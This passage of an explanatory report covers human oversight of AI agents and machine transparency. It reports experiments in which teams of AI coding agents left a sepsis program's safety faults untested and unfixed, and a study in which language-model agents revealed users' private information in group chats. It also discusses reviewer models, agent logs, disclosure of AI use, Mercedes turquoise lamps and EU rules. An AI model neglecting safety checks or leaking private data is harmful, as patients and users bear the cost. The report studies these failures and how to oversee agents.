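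Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. Psychologists described it among human bystanders in the 1960s. The agents mostly kept to their assigned parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to fix the fault once they had discovered it. EASA's rule that each task has exactly one holder would not have helped, because every part already had one, and nobody was assigned to check that the parts worked safely together.

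The researchers then varied the team. Some teams had a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for making the whole program safe and could edit any file. Some had a safety document, a specification that the project manager wrote before dividing the work. The table gives each arrangement's average gain over the basic team, and the share of that gain that disappears once the analysis accounts for testing, discovering and fixing.

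| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13, not statistically significant | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead helped because one agent had a reason to test the whole program and the authority to repair it. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found problems, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious in its own part of the program. These different effects would explain why using both gave the most reliable results.

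A group chat lets an agent mention a problem, but does not make any agent responsible for solving it. The chat helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, which suggests that some models can organise themselves this way, but a designer could not rely on it. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help either, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole did not reliably help either. When every coder gets that instruction, each can still leave the problem to the others.

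The other tasks gave weaker support. In one, agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. Teams with both a safety lead and a safety document came within a few points of the single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. On ten consulting assignments, Opus 4.1 teams wrote proposals that were less ethical than a single agent's, and adding an independent ethics lead corrected this.

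All the models came from one company, and the link between checking and safety is a correlation, since the researchers did not randomly choose which runs would test the program. Another model judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested, discovered or fixed anything, and it was given each run's final score. It was instructed not to reason backwards from the score, but the score may still have influenced its judgements. The effect of appointing a lead does not depend on those judgements, because the sepsis program's score came from counting missed patients.

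The person in charge can make one agent the safety lead with a few sentences of instructions, but remains accountable. Because the lead can change everyone's work, the person should check its changes before those of the other agents.

### New models under old permissions

A permission applies to an action, whichever model chooses it. If a user has told a coding tool to always allow a certain command, the rule normally stays in force when the company replaces the model. The new model may use the command more often or for new purposes. Railway had a similar problem with its API. For years, the API had received deletion commands from scripts written by engineers who knew why each command was there. When an agent sent a request, the API handled it in exactly the same way.

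In the team experiments, all five models had the same instructions and tools, yet the safety gap on the sepsis task ranged from 1 point to 59. A good result on one task also did not predict a good result on another, since Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on the recommender. An employer who has tested one model with a set of permissions should therefore test its replacement on the same tasks before giving it those permissions. The tests should include cases where the right action is to stop and ask.

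To test its reviewing model, Cursor's engineers labelled 6,122 examples from about 12 hours of their colleagues' sessions and invented cases of dangerous behaviour too rare to appear in those sessions. They ran the same case repeatedly, because if the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, the rule was probably vague. Whenever they changed the rules, they also had to update the labels, or they would have tested the new reviewer against the old policy.

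### Who reads the logs

Most coding agents keep a log of requests, commands and results. The logs in SWE-chat average more than 600 events per session, too many for anyone to read routinely. Anthropic recommends that companies monitor agents after release and give users a trustworthy view of what the agents are doing. But Anthropic cannot link separate API requests into sessions, so it may see a deletion without the steps that led to it. Only the firm that built the agent can keep the complete record, and it has to decide who reads that record and when.

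Yu and colleagues suggest checking the reviewers as well. Teams could rotate reviewers so that nobody reviews too many of an agent's changes, send long runs of approvals to a second person, and show reviewers their approval rates over time alongside the faults that appeared later. The fault record matters most, because a long run of approvals may mean that the agent did good work. It also provides a count of the errors that people let through, which Anthropic's study lacked.

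## Experiments on what machines should tell people

A coding agent's log can run to hundreds of events, but a user who may have to step in needs a much shorter message. Researchers have tested what such messages should contain, mostly with volunteers and simulated robots. Since August 2026, the European Union has normally required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

### Four messages and who needs them

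A machine can tell people that it is a machine, what it is doing and will do next, why, and how sure it is. It can also give some of this information without the rest. For example, a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain shows how sure the forecaster is but not why, and a chatbot can say it is an AI without saying how often it is wrong.

| Message | Operator | Person affected by the result | Bystander |
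|---|---|---|---|
| A machine is acting | Needs to know when control passes to or from it | Can ask for a human instead | Knows not to look for a driver's nod |
| What it is doing and will do next | Can step in before the action | Can plan around it | Needs this most, for example to cross a road |
| Why | Can judge a doubtful decision | Can challenge the decision | Seldom has time for it |
| How sure it is | Can decide what to check | Can decide whether to seek a second opinion | Seldom has time for it |

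*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a Delft University of Technology dissertation, separates the second message from the third. It defines transparency as disclosing information, such as an action, and explainability as clarifying that information, usually with a reason.

### A rescue robot with and without reasons

In one experiment, 72 people each worked with a simulated robot in a search and rescue game. They had ten minutes to find eight victims and bring them to a drop zone in a set order. Verhagen compared four versions of the robot, with 18 people for each. The silent version spoke only to ask for help it needed. The transparent version also reported its actions, such as moving to a particular area. The explainable version added reasons, such as that the area was the closest one not yet searched. The adaptive version gave most reasons only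 once and sent fewer messages in the last five minutes.

Each participant played two games. In one, the person and the robot had four victims each and could work almost separately. In the other, they shared all eight, and the robot needed help because it could not carry critically injured adults or tell an injured boy from a girl. Verhagen paused each game twice to ask participants what the robot was doing, where it was and what it had found. Afterwards, they rated their workload from 0 to 100.

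| Robot | Correct answers, separate work | Correct answers, shared work | Workload, separate work | Workload, shared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% | 39 | 45 |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% | 35 | 39 |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% | 30 | 37 |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% | 34 | 37 |

When they worked separately, people with the silent robot did about as well as if they had guessed among the five answers that most questions offered. People with the other three versions did better. When the work was shared, only people with the explainable robot did significantly better than those with the silent one. But people with the adaptive robot scored within two points of those with the explainable one, so this is weak evidence that a robot must keep repeating its reasons.

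EASA expects closer teamwork to need more communication, but in this experiment the robot's messages improved people's knowledge more when the person and the robot worked separately. One likely reason is that people who share a task with the robot have to watch it anyway. The silent robot's requests for help also gave people some information, and several of the questions differed between the games.

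The extra messages increased trust, but they did not measurably increase workload or clearly improve the team's performance, which combined speed, accuracy and the number of victims rescued. A trust rating for the silent robot was higher than a randomly chosen rating from the whole experiment about 23 per cent of the time, compared with 58 to 61 per cent for the other versions. Giving reasons did not raise trust any further than reporting actions did, although people left more of the victims they had found to a robot that gave reasons than to the silent one.

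All four versions followed the same rules and were equally competent, so the difference in trust came from the messages. The trust was deserved in this game because the robot was reliable, but the same messages might have raised trust in an unreliable robot just as much. Knowing what the robot was doing predicted how well a team performed, especially when the work was shared, but trust did not.

### After wrong advice

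In a second experiment, with 80 people, the robot made one mistake. Heavy rain fell three times during the rescue game, and anyone outside lost ten points and could not move until it stopped. Before each storm, the robot advised the person either to shelter or to carry on. Its advice was right the first and third times. The second time, it forecast light rain and told people to continue, then apologised and explained that the rain had been heavier than it predicted.

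Average trust fell from 4.0 to 3.2 on a five-point scale after the mistake and recovered to 3.6 after the next correct forecast. Verhagen divided participants into four groups according to how much they and the robot depended on each other. In the two groups that could or had to lift victims and clear obstacles with the robot, trust fell further and did not fully recover. It also followed the robot's record more closely, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.69, compared with 0.40 and 0.42 in the groups that worked separately. Verhagen takes this as a sign that joint work helps people calibrate their trust. But with only three measurements of trust, a group whose trust simply swings more widely will tend to show a higher correlation.

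People's behavior differed from their reported trust. The published averages imply that 58 of the 80 followed the first piece of advice, 60 followed the second, which was wrong, and 68 followed the third. More people followed the robot's advice just after their reported trust had reached its lowest point. This may have been sensible, because sheltering takes a few seconds and a storm takes away ten points, so anyone who has just lost points has a reason to shelter, no matter who suggests it. But because reports and behavior can differ, a questionnaire cannot establish whether trust is calibrated, which depends on when people rely on the machine.

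The robot gave its wrong forecast without indicating any doubt. If it had reported 60 per cent confidence in light rain, a participant could have weighed a 40 per cent chance of losing ten points, an average loss of four, against a short delay. A stated confidence is useful only if it is accurate, meaning that about 60 per cent of the forecasts a robot gives at 60 per cent confidence come true. Verhagen cites earlier studies in which confidence scores helped people judge better when to trust a machine, but did not test such scores in these experiments.

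### Explanations that led people to take over

In a third experiment, 72 people supervised two simulated firefighting robots, one after the other. Some decisions were morally difficult, such as whether to send firefighters into a burning building to rescue someone. Each robot scored a decision's moral sensitivity from 0 to 6 and left the decision to the human if the score passed a threshold. The threshold was 3.5 for one robot and 5.0 for the more autonomous one. The person could always take a decision back from the robot or hand one to it.

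Every participant saw the options and the score. One group also saw how much each fact about the fire had contributed to the score, and another also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. Neither addition changed trust in the robots. People who saw the consequences overrode the robot's division of decisions slightly more often, mainly by taking decisions themselves. Seeing the consequences seems to have reminded them that they were responsible for the outcome. A breakdown of the score shows how the robot calculated it but gives a supervisor less reason to act.

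Nearly half the participants noticed no difference between the two robots, although one left 71 per cent of decisions to them and the other left only 19 per cent. These participants had received a message about every decision but did not realise how much authority the robot held overall. A running total on the screen might have helped. In an earlier survey, people became uncomfortable with a machine making decisions that scored 4.2 or above. When the more autonomous robot kept such a decision, participants took it back only 27 per cent of the time.

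Verhagen also tested a real robot in a mock building built from moving boxes, blurring the camera image to imitate smoke. Four people drove the robot by joystick and also used a system in which it proposed three destinations, explained them with a chart and drove to the one they chose. They crashed less with this system (a median of 0.5 times instead of 3) but found only a third of the victims, compared with three-quarters by joystick. They still valued the help with driving, though two hardly used the chart.

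Another 26 people watched videos of both methods and judged the new system harder to use and more work for the operator. Neither group's results can show how useful the explanations were, because the two methods differed in both the robot's independence and its explanations. Still, the chart went unused, which suggests that designers should check whether operators want a reason before putting one on the screen.

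### Asking only when a message seems sensitive

A machine can also signal doubt by stopping to ask the user. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how often it should do so. The 450 participants gave real personal information, including facts they did not want the others in a group chat to know. A language-model agent then spoke for them in a simulated version of that chat, either with colleagues or with relatives planning a trip.

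One agent always waited for approval before sending a message. Another asked only when a second model flagged the draft as sensitive, and a third never asked. Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the agent could use all of the person's information, only the parts that were not sensitive, or none, which made nine groups of 50.

Among people whose agent had full access, those with the selective agent reported 0.79 points less privacy concern and 0.49 points more trust on the survey scale than those whose agent always asked. Results for the agent that never asked did not differ significantly from those for the agent that always asked. People also felt more in control with the selective agent, although it gave them fewer chances to stop a message. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire users and shift responsibility onto them, which fits the evidence on programmers who approve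 prompts out of habit.

Feeling in control is only useful if people notice when an agent reveals private information. With full access, every agent revealed something its user had marked as private. Of the users whose agent asked selectively, 68 per cent recognised this, compared with 62 per cent of those whose agent always asked and 58 per cent of those whose agent never asked. Zhang and colleagues present this as a benefit of selective asking, but in groups of 50 the gap between the first two is three people, which could easily be chance.

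The second model also missed 61 of roughly 376 sensitive messages, or about one in six, while raising only three false alarms. When the selective agent misses one, the message goes out before the user can object. Some of the extra trust in it was therefore undeserved. But users who had experienced a missed warning reported lower trust, so they noticed at least some of the errors. A designer could make the detector more cautious, which would mean more interruptions, or let users see afterwards what the agent sent without asking.

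### The cost of disclosing AI use

Reports of what a robot was doing raised trust, but telling people only that AI is involved often lowers it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, studied people and firms that disclose using AI in their work. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, according to the technology news site Verdict. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less after the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less when the designers disclosed it.

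Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to reduced legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job in the way others consider proper. Changing the wording of the disclosure or making it compulsory did not prevent the loss, which was smaller but still present among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

A fall in trust is harmful only if the earlier trust was deserved. Students may wrongly assume that a professor read their essays. Disclosure corrects that belief and lets them ask for a human to regrade the work. But a label can also lower trust without improving judgement. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* reports two experiments with more than 4,000 people in which the label "AI-generated" reduced trust in a news story by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false.

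Suppose a reader believes 80 per cent of true stories and 40 per cent of false ones, and the label cuts both figures by ten percentage points. The reader is no better at telling true stories from false ones. If nine stories in ten are true, the share the reader judges correctly falls from 78 to 70 per cent. A label that also showed the source's error rate, or whether an editor had checked the story, would give the reader a basis for judging the story.

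People who use AI also have a selfish reason to disclose it. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* explains that being exposed by someone else damages trust even more than disclosing it yourself. This may not be enough to make them disclose it. If disclosure lowers trust by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 24 (the second number is invented), someone who cares only about trust does better by hiding the AI unless the chance of exposure is above two in three. That is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory, because otherwise honest people lose trust to competitors who stay silent. The stronger argument is that people cannot decide whether to accept a machine's work or ask for a person's if nobody tells them a machine did it.

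### Turquoise lamps on self-driving cars

Mercedes-Benz has proposed using lights to show pedestrians and other drivers when a car is driving itself, since they have no screen on which to read its messages. Its level 3 system, Drive Pilot, switches on turquoise lights at the front and rear of the car and in the door mirrors while it is driving. Mercedes-Benz says the lights also help police determine whether the person at the wheel is allowed to do something else. Without them, an officer who sees a driver watching a film would have to stop the car to find out.

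The lamps need a common colour because road users have only a moment to interpret them. If every maker chose its own, pedestrians would have to learn a different colour for each brand. Red, amber, green and blue already have meanings on the road, so Mercedes-Benz chose turquoise, which is easy to see and hard to confuse with traffic signals or emergency lights. SAE's recommended practice for such lamps, J3134, describes the same colour.

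There is much less evidence about how people respond to a car with its marker lamps lit. The tests that Mercedes cites support the choice of turquoise but do not show that pedestrians or drivers behave more safely around it. The California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024) explains that California allowed the lamps specifically to study other road users' reactions, but it contains no findings. The California tests were on freeways, where there are hardly any pedestrians, so they could reveal more about drivers than about pedestrians.

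Some drivers might use the lamps to choose which car to cut in front of, if they expect automated cars to brake and never retaliate. Some pedestrians might step out for the same reason, and others might misread the lamps as a sign that the car has seen them. The lamps shine continuously while the system is on, so a person at the kerb can't tell from them whether the car is about to stop or keep going, which is what that person most needs to know.

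The signal also loses its meaning if cars that cannot drive themselves display it. An author at Stanford CIS visited showrooms and found signs that some makers were marketing cars with turquoise lamps but no working automated driving system. A law reserving the colour for self-driving cars would prevent this, but regulators in the main car markets are generally sceptical of new exterior lights. The American federal standard bans any additional lamp that makes the required ones less effective.

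California and Nevada approved Mercedes's turquoise lights in December 2023, according to Electrek's *If you see a Mercedes EQS with turquoise lights, it’s driving itself* (2023). Electronic Design's *How to Tell When a Mercedes-Benz Vehicle is Driving Itself* reports different terms for each state. California's permit covered test cars for an initial two years, so by late 2026 it is valid only if the state has renewed it. Nevada's permit covers production cars of the 2026 model year and lasts until the state changes its law. Since Mercedes is dropping level 3 from new American cars, few drivers in Nevada are likely to see the lights.

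### The duty to disclose in Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act legally requires the first of the four messages. A provider, usually the company that develops the system, must ensure that people who interact directly with the system know they are dealing with an AI. The duty covers chatbots, voice assistants and agents. According to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026), the purpose is to help people recognise AI and to reduce deception and manipulation.

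There are two main exceptions. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that a provider need not inform people where the AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in the circumstances, and that certain law enforcement uses are exempt. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 interpret "obvious" narrowly. According to another firm, Gleiss Lutz, a chatbot that recommends products in an online shop does not usually count as obvious, and the test is stricter if the audience includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities. Under the guidelines, agents should also identify themselves to the people instructing them at key steps and at every new interaction.

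This duty would not have helped the students in the grading experiment, because they deal with the professor and not directly with the AI. It also does not require a chatbot's answers to include a confidence level, so a company can comply fully while its chatbot presents wrong answers as certain. The notice is still useful because a user who believes a person is answering will look for the wrong kinds of mistake.

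The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. A July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed some other parts of the article. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the amendment did not delay this duty. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* explains that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial, and that different watermark detectors must work together from 2 February 2027.
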